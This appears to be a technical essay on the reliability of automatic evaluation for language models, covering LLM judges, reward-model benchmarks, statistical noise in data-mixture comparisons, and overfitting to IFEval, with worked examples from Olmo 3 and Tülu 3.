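| Pairwise accuracy | English, all tasks | English, short answers | English, long answers | Swedish, all tasks | Swedish, long answers |
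|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with reference answers | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| BERTScore | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.54 | – | – |
| GPT-4 without references | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

For short answers in English, ROUGE-L tracked human preference nearly as well as GPT-4 did, and it costs almost nothing. It still failed on some short-answer tasks. In one, the possible answers included "B entails A" and "B contradicts A", which share two of their three words, so a wrong answer scored 0.66.

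The human ratings were tied for 55.7% of pairs, averaged over the English tasks. A score that was tied for every pair would therefore reach about 0.56, and GPT-4 without references was only about 0.06 above that. It gave a 1 to only 65% of the answers that people rated 1, compared with 88% when it had the references.

On long answers, the best English result was 0.58. It is unclear whether that beats calling everything a tie, because Doostmohammadi and colleagues give no separate tie rate for long answers. With three possible ratings, that rate could be as low as a third. GPT-4's ratings of long answers did correlate with the human ratings, with a Kendall's τ of 0.48 with references and 0.31 without, whereas a constant score would have no correlation. But agreement was poor on long, open-ended answers without references, where developers most need a judge.

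The Swedish results are less clear than the study's conclusion suggests. Doostmohammadi and colleagues write that agreement fell by 0.074 for ROUGE-L and by 0.044 for GPT-4 without references, but the averages in their table fell by only 0.053 and 0.002. GPT-4 without references did worse in Swedish on short answers and better on long ones. ROUGE-L's drop is easier to explain because models trained in Swedish sometimes replaced the required label with a synonym, such as *sannolikt* ("probable") for *troligt* ("likely").

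These figures also measure how well a score ranks answers more than how well it ranks models. Doostmohammadi and colleagues compared every pair of answers within a task, including answers to different prompts. Six configurations answering 15 English prompts give 90 answers and 4,005 pairs per task, but only 225 of those pairs are two models' answers to the same prompt.

### What judges achieve on the common benchmarks

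MT-Bench, a 2023 benchmark that uses GPT-4 as a judge, is the usual source for the claim that model judges are as good as people. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, report that the MT-Bench judge agreed with expert annotators 85% of the time, but that the judges did not consistently reproduce the human ranking of the best models.

Agreement is lower on votes from the public about strong models. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues tested how well judges and reward models predicted 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes on answers by 20 leading models. The figures below are for the harder prompts. Accuracy is the share of individual votes that a judge predicted correctly, and Spearman's rank correlation compares the judge's ranking of the 20 models with the human one.

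| Judge or reward model | Accuracy | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Arena-Hard instructions | 67.7% | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o, AlpacaEval instructions | 67.1% | 0.93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Arena-Hard instructions | 67.3% | 0.97 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AlpacaEval instructions | 65.3% | 0.85 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 |
| NaiveVerbosityModel, a baseline based on length | 59.8% | 0.34 |

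The Skywork reward model predicted single votes worse than the length baseline did, yet ranked the models almost perfectly. This is possible if its errors are random. Suppose people prefer model A to model B in a share *w* of comparisons, and a judge matches each vote with probability *a*, whichever model the person chose. The judge's win rate for A is then

½ + (2a − 1)(w − ½)

With *a* = 0.57 and *w* = 0.60, A's measured win rate is 51.4%. A still wins, but its margin over 50% falls from 10 points to 1.4, so the developer needs about 50 times as many comparisons to be equally sure of the lead. More comparisons do not help the length baseline, because it makes the same mistake whenever a model writes long answers.

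Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much worse at ranking the candidates with AlpacaEval's prompt than with Arena-Hard's, which shows that a meta-evaluation tests the judge together with its prompt.

More recent work suggests that the problem remains. According to *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (2025), *JUDGE-BENCH*, by Bavaresco and colleagues, found that agreement with people varied widely across tasks and models. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) cites evidence that judges often apply their own reading of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt, and mix up criteria such as fluency and relevance. High agreement on an overall verdict is therefore weak evidence that a judge can grade one quality separately.

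Judges have also become stronger since GPT-4. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested judges and reward models on choosing the one good answer out of four, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. Without reference answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.8% in mathematics and 75.5% on factual errors. On requests with an exact requirement, such as avoiding the letter "u", it scored 61.9% and Claude Opus 4 scored 41.9%. Both models are now more than a year old. The test measures whether a judge recognises correct answers, which isn't quite the same as predicting what people like.

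A few human labels can help an automatic judge agree much more closely with people. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) reports on grading search results under guidelines that did not set exact boundaries between grades. Sixteen human labels per topic raised program-based judges' agreement with people by 0.10 to 0.17, on a scale where 1 is perfect. More than half of that gain came from the first four labels, one for each grade. The labels also helped model judges, but Anthropic's Sonnet still graded too high on one collection.

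### Why a high correlation says little about similar checkpoints

Most of these tests compare models of quite different quality, whereas a developer often has to choose between two checkpoints from the same run. Suppose each candidate's automatic score is its true quality plus an error, and the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 3 points. The correlation between score and quality is

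r = σ_q / √(σ_q² + 3²)

where σ_q is the standard deviation of true quality among the candidates. If quality varies by 10 points, r = 10/√109 = 0.96. If it varies by 1 point, r = 1/√10 = 0.32. The score is equally accurate in both cases, and only the group of candidates has changed. Statisticians call this restriction of range.

When two candidates differ by 10 points, the better one gets the higher score 99% of the time, but with a difference of 1 point this falls to 59%, little better than chance.

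A single very weak model in the test set can make a score seem to track human preference well. In an example from Deutsch and colleagues, adding one extreme point produced a Pearson correlation of 0.99, while Kendall's τ was 0.82.

The averages in Doostmohammadi and colleagues' study show the same effect. Across the 12 configurations, the correlation between GPT-4's correctness ratings and the human ones works out at about 0.97. But someone choosing between English and mixed training data for one base model would have learned little from GPT-4. These are the average ratings on the English tests, scaled from 0 to 100:

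| Base model | People: English data | People: mixed data | GPT-4: English data | GPT-4: mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 47 | 47 | 51 | 47 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40 | 41 | 44 | 43 |
| GPT-SW3 6.7B | 35 | 35 | 36 | 35 |

GPT-4 favoured the English data every time, whereas people saw almost no difference. In these comparisons, the wrong choice would have lowered the human rating by at most about a point. On the Swedish tests, where the human ratings differed by two or three points, GPT-4 favoured the same data as people for all three models.

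Dorner and colleagues showed that a judge that agrees with people on a share *r* of answers can overrate or underrate a model's average score by as much as 1 − *r*. In the worst case, it overrates one model and underrates another by that much, so their ranking is only guaranteed to be correct if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − *r*). At 85% agreement, that is 30 percentage points. To guarantee the ranking of two models that differ by 2 points, the judge would need more than 99% agreement on each of them.

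A judge can even reverse the ranking. Suppose its own answers to 100 yes-or-no questions serve as the answer key, and 80 of them are right. Candidates A and B both get those 80 right, but A gets 85 right in total and B gets 95. The judge's key gives A 95 and B 85, because it marks a correct answer wrong wherever the judge made a mistake. Real cases are usually milder. When Dorner and colleagues used answers from Llama 3 70B, which was right 79% of the time, to mark the ten best models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the order changed a great deal but did not fully reverse.

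### When shared errors cancel

A good reply to this argument is that two checkpoints from the same run write similar answers, so the judge probably makes similar mistakes about both. If it overrates each by 3 points, the difference between them is still right. Dorner and colleagues note more generally that a judge's bias leaves the ranking of models unchanged if it is the same for all of them.

How much this helps depends on *c*, the correlation between the two errors. The error in the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 3√(2(1 − *c*)).

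| Correlation between errors | Standard deviation of the error in the difference | Chance of choosing the better of two candidates 1 point apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 63% |
| 0.9 | 1.3 | 77% |
| 0.99 | 0.4 | 99% |

A one-point difference between two scores is reliable only if their errors are very similar. That is plausible for neighbouring checkpoints that answer the same prompts with the same length, format and tone. Dropping a difficult prompt or a strict judge would then shift both scores similarly.

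The reply fails when the candidates differ in something the judge misjudges. In Dubois and colleagues' experiment with AlpacaEval, telling the same model to be brief or detailed greatly changed its raw win rate. A data mixture with longer answers, or with answers from the judge's own model family, can have a similar effect. Two checkpoints far apart in a reinforcement learning run may also differ in these ways. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns of biased or unstable results when a judge is better on some parts of the test set than on others. If two checkpoints differ mainly in mathematics, the comparison depends on the judge's accuracy in mathematics.

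A developer can get a quick, rough idea of whether a score makes similar errors on two candidate models by comparing their answers' average length, use of lists and rate of refusals. If these match, it is reasonable to assume that the errors are similar. If they don't, people need to compare a sample of the two models' answers, because a correlation measured on other models can't show whether the score ranks these two as people would.

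### Do tests of reward models predict the trained model?

Developers test reward models on pairs of answers where the better one is known. RewardBench was the first widely used test of this kind. But *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations, found that among top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse language models.

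To test this, Frick and colleagues had nine reward models each choose among 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. They then ran DPO on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with each set of choices and put the resulting models on Chatbot Arena, where people cast 12,190 votes. The table lists five of the nine reward models, again with accuracy and rank correlation on the harder prompts.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Rank correlation | Arena score of the trained model |
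|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 1178 before this training, so the two Skywork reward models brought no measurable improvement, even though one of them had ranked other developers' models almost perfectly. Across all nine reward models, accuracy on single votes best predicted the trained model's score, and rank correlation across models barely predicted it. Developers therefore need to test a score for its intended use.

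Frick and colleagues got their best prediction, a correlation of 0.80, when they gave weight to each reward model's worst categories of prompt rather than relying on its average. They suggest that the language model exploits any area where the reward model is weak. However, they had only nine reward models, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.96, and 0.80 was the highest of several correlations they tried.

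Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 with harder questions. Most come from users' unpublished prompts, so that reward models could not have trained on them. The benchmark's 1,865 prompts cover six areas. One area has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, where a good reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally and both above any wrong answer. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench.

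Malik and colleagues first used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from a Tülu 3 checkpoint. RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results. The researchers then trained the same checkpoint by PPO with 17 of the reward models, and this time the benchmark only helped to identify the worst ones. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar results, close to the 60.3 that Tülu 3 reached with DPO. This similarity may come partly from the method, since the researchers tried various settings and reported the best checkpoint for each reward model.

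Some high-scoring reward models worked poorly in PPO training because they came from a different line of models than the one being trained. A reward model built on Llama's instruction-tuned version often failed to improve the Tülu checkpoint, even though both descended from the same Llama base model. Training the reward model on different prompts from those used in PPO also worsened results. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the top scorer.

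The two projects also predict different outcomes. Frick and colleagues measured the trained models by human votes, while Malik and colleagues used benchmarks such as GSM8K, IFEval and AlpacaEval 2. The correlation of 0.87 therefore shows that one automatic score predicts others.

### How many human labels a judge can save

If a judge is biased, a developer can use human labels to measure the bias and subtract it. Suppose a judge picks a candidate in 60% of 10,000 comparisons. On 200 other comparisons, which people have also judged, the judge picks the candidate in 58% and people pick it in 52%. The judge overstates the win rate by 6 points, so the corrected win rate is 60 − 6 = 54%. This method, called prediction-powered inference, gives the right answer on average however inaccurate the judge is. But the correction is estimated from only 200 labels, so it has its own margin of error.

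Dorner and colleagues showed how much a judge can reduce that margin. If the judge's verdicts have correlation ρ with the human ones, a developer needs at least 1 − ρ² times as many human labels as it would without the judge, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. This limit applies to any unbiased method, as long as the developer picks the examples for labelling at random and treats the judge as a black box.

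They then considered a judge that is no better than the model it judges, which they define as one that agrees with the true verdicts at least 50% of the time but no more often than the model answers correctly. In that case ρ² is at most one half, so the judge saves at most half of the labels.

For comparisons between two answers, the condition often doesn't hold, because a candidate may win only 50% of the time while the judge agrees with people on 80% of pairs. The general formula still applies. If the win rate is 50% and the judge errs equally often in both directions, ρ = 2a − 1, where *a* is its agreement with people. A developer who would need 400 human judgements without a judge then needs:

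| Agreement with people | Human judgements still needed | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 348 | 13% |
| 80% | 256 | 36% |
| 85% | 204 | 49% |
| 95% | 76 | 81% |

MT-Bench's 85% agreement thus corresponds to saving about half of the labels, and the 68% that GPT-4o reached on Chatbot Arena votes corresponds to saving very few. Dorner and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. GPT-4 always saved less than half of the labels on MT-Bench, and on MMLU the savings exceeded half only when a leading model judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. When the judge gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts, the savings rose somewhat and just passed half for one other model.

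The limit on how many labels a judge can save is higher when judging is easier than answering, or when the judge is much stronger than the candidate. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the candidate can save up to three quarters of the labels. This helps developers of small models, who can use a far better model as the judge, but developers of the strongest models have no such judge.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) is more favourable to judges. It found that judge scores, once corrected for the judge's errors, can give a more precise estimate than human labels alone. The advantage was largest when the true rate was near 50% and grew with the judge's accuracy. This is compatible with the limit, because a modest saving in labels amounts to a modest gain in precision. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also treats the judge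 as a faulty measuring instrument, and calibrates it on a small set labelled by both the judge and humans.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) starts from a chosen precision and estimates how many human labels a developer needs to reach it. It describes replacing human raters entirely as acceptable when the stakes are low and the quality being judged is well defined. Expert ratings remain the standard for questions that depend on values, such as safety or mental health.

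These methods reduce the number of human labels needed to estimate one candidate's quality. A developer who ranks 120 candidates by the judge's uncorrected scores needs no human labels, but relies on the judge's errors being nearly the same for all of them.

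## Comparing data mixtures and settings

Developers choose a training recipe by training a model on each of several data mixtures, or with each of several settings, and comparing the scores. The best recipe often leads by only a point or two, so chance or the way developers average the test scores can determine which recipe scores highest.

### Adding one dataset at a time

For the SFT stage of Olmo 3's reasoning branch, Ettinger and colleagues began with a base mix of 100,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, a public dataset of reasoning problems. They trained one model on the base mix alone, and others on the base mix plus up to 100,000 examples from one more source. In two further runs, they only replaced the code examples in the base mix. The table shows six of the nine tests. HumanEval+ and MBPP both test programming.

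| Training data | Average of nine tests | GPQA | MATH | HumanEval+ | MBPP | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base mix | 39.2 | 31.0 | 74.6 | 35.4 | 34.7 | 19.0 | 35.7 |
| + Aya (multilingual) | 41.9 | 33.9 | 74.0 | 30.5 | 36.0 | 30.2 | 39.6 |
| + WildChat and OpenAssistant (chats) | 44.2 | 31.7 | 74.0 | 28.7 | 38.4 | 38.5 | 48.8 |
| + Persona instructions | 45.9 | 31.3 | 74.5 | 25.0 | 33.9 | 34.2 | 70.4 |
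| + Safety | 40.9 | 30.1 | 74.2 | 31.7 | 33.1 | 33.0 | 40.9 |
| + Synthetic 2 (verified answers) | 47.3 | 35.5 | 82.0 | 39.6 | 39.7 | 26.9 | 53.4 |
| Code replaced by Nemotron code | 34.5 | 33.0 | 74.4 | 22.6 | 26.2 | 16.6 | 26.6 |
| Code replaced by Python algorithms | 36.9 | 33.0 | 72.1 | 30.5 | 37.8 | 18.1 | 29.4 |

The persona instructions are prompts that a language model wrote from the point of view of invented people, with requirements a program can check. Adding them raised the average score by 6.7 points, 3.9 of which came from IFEval, but lowered the HumanEval+ score from 35.4 to 25.0.

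Synthetic 2 has the highest average, but only under one choice of weights. Of the nine tests, two each cover knowledge, reasoning and code, and one each covers mathematics, instruction following and chat, so a plain average counts code twice as heavily as chat. A developer could instead weight the six skills equally, or give AlpacaEval half the weight because open-ended writing and brainstorming made up more than half of the requests from InstructGPT's customers.

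| Added data | Nine tests equal | Six skills equal | Half AlpacaEval, half the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic 2 | **47.3** | 49.0 | 38.4 |
| Persona instructions | 45.9 | **49.4** | 40.8 |
| WildChat and OpenAssistant | 44.2 | 46.6 | **41.7** |

Each weighting has a different winner. No weighting is correct in general, but a developer who fixes the weights before seeing the scores can't adjust them, even unintentionally, to favour a preferred dataset.

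### What small mixture tests leave out

The runs with an added dataset trained on up to twice as many examples as the base run, so some of their gains may come from the extra training rather than from the particular data added. A run with 100,000 more examples of the same kind as the base mix would have shown how much, but the published results don't include one.

Ettinger and colleagues found that each dataset generally helped on at least one test, and they included at least part of every dataset in the final mixture. This rule is very lenient, because a useless dataset with an even chance of raising each of nine independent scores will raise at least one of them 99.8% of the time. Switching to the Nemotron code lowered eight of the nine scores and raised only GPQA, the noisiest test in the suite, by 2.0 points. The final mixture still contains 113,777 Nemotron examples.

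Testing datasets one at a time also misses how they work together. For the preference stage of the branch that answers directly, the same researchers compared pairs made from a strong and a weak model (average score 57.6), pairs labelled by a model judge (57.4), and a combination of the two (60.4). About two thirds of the combination's lead over the strong-and-weak pairs came from BigBench-Hard, a set of reasoning problems, where training on the two kinds of pairs separately gave scores of 49.5 and 53.6 and training on both gave 66.9. A dataset's subject is not a safe guide to its effect either, since raising the share of code prompts in the preference data lowered the code scores.

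The right amount of data varies too. In preference tuning, AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic scores rose up to about 75,000–100,000 pairs and then levelled off or fell, while AIME 2024 scores kept improving past that point. Ettinger and colleagues therefore tried several dataset sizes and learning rates. If a developer compares two mixtures at a single size and learning rate, the better score may only show which mixture suits those settings, so the settings should be tuned equally thoroughly for each mixture.

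Small tests save compute, but their results may not hold for the final model. The SFT mixture tests used a checkpoint of the older OLMo 2. For the largest Tülu 3 model, Lambert and colleagues dropped two of the three training sets they had used for reinforcement learning on the smaller models, because the large model already scored near the top on GSM8K and the IFEval-style data hardly helped it. Repeating every comparison at full size would take too much compute. Even for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, evaluation alone took 10–20% of the compute used in development. For the preference stage of the reasoning branch, where answers are long, Ettinger and colleagues compared only the three prompt mixtures that had done best in the direct branch.

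### Three sources of noise

Two equally good recipes will rarely get the same score. The differences come from three sources.

- **The answers.** A program usually picks tokens with some randomness, so the same model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. A model judge may also change its verdict.
- **The questions.** A benchmark contains a small sample of the questions it could have contained. Another sample might favour the other recipe.
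- **The training seed.** The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. Training twice on the same data with different seeds gives two somewhat different models.

Suppose a model always solves 24 of the 30 problems in a mathematics competition and solves the other six half the time. Its expected score is 90%. Randomness in its answers gives the score a standard deviation of 1.4 points with eight attempts per problem and 0.7 points with 32. Even with unlimited attempts, scores on different sets of 30 similar problems would have a standard deviation of 3.7 points. Using more problems reduces both sources of noise, while making more attempts per problem reduces only the noise from the answers. Neither reduces the noise from the training seed.

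Few developers measure seed noise, because it requires training the same recipe several times. Ettinger and colleagues give a rough indication of its size. They ran one late training stage of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model twice in parallel, on 100 billion tokens each time, and the two models differed by between 0 and 2.4 points on each of nine scores. This is a single pair of runs from before instruction tuning, and the gaps also include noise from the answers. Still, 2.4 points is larger than many of the differences developers use to choose a mixture.

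### How large a difference has to be

To measure the noise in their tests, Ettinger and colleagues scored 14 finished models three times each, calculated the standard deviation of each model's scores, and averaged the standard deviations.

If two models are each tested once, both scores have this noise, so the standard deviation of the difference between them is √2 times as large. Two AlpacaEval scores must therefore differ by at least 1.96 × √2 × 1.24 = 3.4 points to be distinguishable at the 95% level.

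| Test | Standard deviation of repeated runs | Difference needed, one run each | Difference needed, three runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 1.48 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| AlpacaEval | 1.24 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| IFEval | 0.88 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| AIME 2024 (32 attempts per problem) | 0.54 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| HumanEval+ (10 attempts per problem) | 0.46 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| MMLU | 0.22 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

A one-point lead on MMLU therefore exceeds this noise, but a three-point lead on GPQA does not. Standard deviations estimated from three runs tend to be slightly low, so the true thresholds are probably a little higher. The standard deviations also cover only the noise in the answers, because every run used the same questions and trained models.

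By this standard, the 2.0-point GPQA gain from the Nemotron code could easily be chance. The average over nine tests is steadier because errors on separate tests partly cancel. If those errors are independent, the averages of two mixtures need to differ by roughly 0.7 to 0.9 points to meet the same standard. Synthetic 2's lead of 1.4 points over the persona instructions is larger than that, but it would not hold if the tests were weighted differently.

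Chang and colleagues found that their reasoning stage raised Rufus-Air's GPQA score but lowered its AIME 2025 score by 2.8 points and its AIME 2026 score by 2.6. Repeated tests of the same checkpoint on AIME 2025, with eight attempts per problem, had differed by 4.6 points, and each of the 30 problems in a year's AIME is worth 3.3 points. They concluded that the drops were within the noise.

That was a reasonable decision, but it doesn't show that the model lost nothing. The tests from both years measure the same skill, and both scores fell by about the same amount, which is weak evidence of a small real loss. There were too few problems to detect a three-point loss or rule one out, so the developer would have needed more if a loss of that size mattered.

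### Paired comparisons

When two candidates answer the same questions, a developer can compare them question by question. This removes much of the noise from the choice of questions, because questions that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the comparison.

HumanEval+ has 164 problems, and every score in the mixture table matches a whole number of them, so the models apparently had one attempt at each. The model trained on the base mix solved 58, and the model trained on the mix with persona instructions solved 41. If the two models had answered separate sets of 164 problems, the difference of 10.4 points would have a standard error of 5.0 points. The drop would then be 2.1 standard errors, which is only just significant.

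With paired results, the standard error depends on how often the models disagree. Let *b* be the number of problems that only the base model solved, and *c* the number that only the other model solved. The difference is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is about √(*b* + *c*)/*n*. The counts below are invented, but *b* − *c* has to be 17.

| | Only the base model solved | Only the other model solved | Standard error | Difference in standard errors |
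|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models mostly agree | 25 | 8 | 3.5 points | 3.0 |
| Models often disagree | 37 | 20 | 4.6 points | 2.3 |

The more alike two candidates are, the more a paired comparison helps. It requires no extra testing if the developer saves the result for each question and not only the total.

Pairing doesn't remove seed noise, because an unlucky training run can be worse on many questions at once, so the developer has to train again to address it. Ettinger and colleagues did something similar for the direct branch by repeating the mixture tests with another base mix. Instruction-following data again lowered HumanEval+, from 23.2 to 14.6, and two drops of this size are more convincing than one. However, MBPP fell by only 0.8 points with the persona instructions, so the data may have disrupted something specific to HumanEval+, such as the format of its answers, more than the ability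 to program.

Repeating training runs also leaves less compute for other comparisons. With a budget for 12 runs, a developer can test 12 mixtures once each or four mixtures three times each. A sensible compromise is to try many mixtures once, drop the clearly bad ones, and repeat only the few with the best scores.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

Choosing the candidate with the highest score also favors lucky scores. Suppose ten candidates are equally good and each gets one AlpacaEval run, with a standard deviation of 1.24 points. The highest of the ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true value, so the winner will look about 1.9 points better than it is.

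| Equally good candidates | How much the best one is overrated on average |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 points |
| 5 | 1.4 points |
| 10 | 1.9 points |
| 100 | 3.1 points |

When the candidates do differ, part of the winner's lead is real. If the true differences are as large as the noise, the best of ten will score 2.7 points above the average candidate but actually be about 1.35 points better. Choosing by score is still worthwhile, but the developer should expect half of the lead to disappear on the next test.

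The effect makes comparisons with a baseline unfair, because the baseline is usually run only once. For Olmo 3's preference data, Ettinger and colleagues designed nine mixtures by hand and compared them with near-uniform random sampling, which they describe as a strong baseline. They found that the hand-made mixtures did better. If all nine had been exactly as good as the baseline, the best of them would still have scored about 1.5 standard deviations above the baseline's true quality.

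A scoring method can also seem more accurate than it is when it is chosen and tested on the same data. Lambert and colleagues built HREF, a test covering 11 kinds of request, and tried several judges and ways of scoring for it. They collected four human judgements for each pair of answers and, for each kind of request, chose the method that agreed best with people. The combined method agreed with people 69.4% of the time, compared with 67% agreement among the people themselves. They measured this on the same judgements they had used to choose the methods, so agreement on new judgements would probably be somewhat lower.

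The remedy is to rescore both the winner and the baseline on the same new prompts, which must have played no part in the choice. Repeating the original test removes the bias from lucky answers, but not the bias from prompts that happened to suit the winner. If the developer then switches to the runner-up because it scores better on the new prompts, those prompts have become part of the selection, and an unbiased estimate requires another set. The same bias inflates public leaderboard scores when developers privately test many versions and publish the best result.

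### Tülu 3's held-out benchmarks

A developer who makes decisions using the same benchmarks for months can overfit to them without training on a test question, because every decision favours whatever raises those scores. Screening the training data for leaked questions does not prevent this. Developers usually guard against it by using development benchmarks to guide their choices and not looking at scores on separate, held-out benchmarks until those choices are final.

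Lambert and colleagues did this for Tülu 3. For each core skill except safety, they set aside at least one held-out test:

| Skill | A development benchmark | A held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU | GPQA |
| Reasoning | BigBench-Hard | AGIEval |
| Mathematics | MATH | DeepMind Mathematics |
| Code | HumanEval | BigCodeBench |
| Instruction following | IFEval | IFEval-OOD |

The held-out tests use separately designed prompts that are more like real use. Many development benchmarks show the model several worked examples, presented as earlier turns of a conversation. The held-out versions instead give clear instructions and specify the answer format.

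After finishing the models, the researchers went back to versions of the 8-billion-parameter SFT model that had each been trained without one part of the data, and scored them on both suites.

| SFT data | Development average | Held-out average | IFEval | IFEval-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 64.1 | 29.9 | 72.8 | 17.6 |
| Without WildChat | 62.8 | 28.8 | 70.1 | 20.8 |
| Without safety data | 63.7 | 29.7 | 71.0 | 17.6 |
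| Without persona data | 59.8 | 29.4 | 53.6 | 18.0 |
| Without mathematics data | 62.2 | 27.4 | 70.6 | 18.3 |

The full mixture has the highest average on both the development and held-out suites, so the held-out tests support the choice of data overall. The benefit of the mathematics data carried over best, since removing them lowered scores by 1.9 points in development and 2.5 on the held-out tests. Removing the persona data, which in Tülu 3 cover mathematics and code as well as instructions, lowered scores by 4.3 points in development but only 0.5 on the held-out tests. Some of the other held-out differences are tiny. On BigCodeBench, the full mixture scored 11.5 and the mixture without safety data scored 10.8, a difference of one problem out of 148.

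The order of the training stages also held up on average. From SFT to the final model, the 8-billion-parameter version rose from 64.9 to 68.8 in development and from 29.9 to 32.4 on the held-out tests. For the 70-billion-parameter version the averages rose from 78.1 to 80.7 and from 41.0 to 44.4. But two skills are less reassuring:

- **Mathematics.** The larger model gained 9.3 points on MATH and 0.1 on DeepMind Mathematics. Lambert and colleagues think formatting is the main reason. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and the models had learned to use it everywhere. On DeepMind Mathematics this interfered with their reasoning and confused the program that extracts the answers.
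- **Code.** The researchers write that the later stages still improved performance on the harder held-out tests for reasoning and code. For code, this is true of the larger model, which rose from 12.2 to 21.6 on BigCodeBench. The smaller one fell from 11.5 to 7.4.

### Overfitting to IFEval

IFEval's requirements fall into 25 types, and a developer can easily write a program that generates training prompts with requirements of the same types. Lambert and colleagues wrote IFEval-OOD ("out of distribution") to test whether models had learned to follow exact instructions in general. It has 52 other requirements, such as ending every sentence with an emoji or starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. People checked that each requirement made sense for its prompt.

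In the SFT comparison, the persona data raised the IFEval score by 19.2 points but lowered the IFEval-OOD score by 0.4. Most of what the model learned from this data applied only to the 25 instruction types in IFEval, so a developer who looked at IFEval alone would have overestimated how much the data improved instruction following in general.

Other developers' models showed a similar gap. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 80.6 on IFEval and 26.1 on IFEval-OOD, compared with 82.4 and 24.3 for the finished Tülu 3 of the same size. Lambert and colleagues concluded that models generally overfit to IFEval. The low IFEval-OOD scores alone don't prove this, because the new requirements may be harder. The change in ranking is stronger evidence, although each model leads by only 1.8 points. The best evidence is still the persona data, which produced a large gain on IFEval but none on IFEval-OOD.

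IFBench, from 2025, continues this approach with another set of unfamiliar requirements, and it separates models that IFEval barely distinguishes. In Chang and colleagues' comparison of open models, a recent Mistral model and GLM-4.5-Air scored 84.0 and 83.0 on IFEval, but 48.0 and 33.6 on IFBench.

The two tests can also rank checkpoints differently. During preference tuning, the score of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model that answers directly fell from 87.7 to 87.3 on IFEval but rose from 29.7 to 36.3 on IFBench. A developer using only IFEval would have seen no reason to keep the tuned model.

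Better training has since narrowed the gap. Ettinger and colleagues used reinforcement learning on prompts that combined up to five requirements, drawn from IFEval and from a training set that accompanies IFBench, and kept IFBench's own requirements for testing. When they extended this training from 750 to 2,300 steps, the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model rose from 89.0 to 93.8 on IFEval and from 47.6 to 68.1 on IFBench. The 20-point gain on unfamiliar requirements is good evidence of a more general skill.

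Rufus-Air scored 76.9 on IFBench in September 2026. But Chang and colleagues tracked IFBench scores throughout SFT and again during the instruction-following stage, so for them it was a development benchmark. A public test stays held-out only for developers who don't use it during development, and developers soon start using a good one. A small private set of requirements, written after the recipe is final, avoids this problem.

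### Choosing individual examples by score

A developer can also score every training example and keep the highest-scoring ones, instead of testing whole datasets. The score may come from a model judge, a reward model, or a calculation of how the example would change the weights.

Judge scores have brought mixed results. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues tried rejection sampling, in which a judge or reward model picked the best of several new answers to each SFT prompt. The gains were minimal for the compute used. They found that publicly available models could struggle to judge which answer was best, and that results were much better when the original answer was kept as an option.

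Ettinger and colleagues used a judge to choose both answers in each preference pair for the direct branch and compared the results with the older OLMo 2 preference data.

| Preference data | Average of nine tests | AlpacaEval | Average of the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 data | 55.5 | 35.2 | 58.1 |
| Newer judge and newer models | 55.4 | 47.5 | 56.4 |
| + answers from weak models | 56.3 | 44.4 | 57.8 |
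| + worst-scored answer as the rejected one | 57.4 | 47.0 | 58.7 |

Using better models and a better judge did not change the average score. The score on AlpacaEval, which also uses a model as judge, rose by 12.3 points, while the average of the other eight tests fell. The researchers suspect that the newer models' answers were all so good that the answers in each pair differed too little. Results improved when they made sure that some answers were poor and used the worst as the rejected one. As delta learning would predict, the judge's score for a single answer was a poor guide to how useful that answer was for training.

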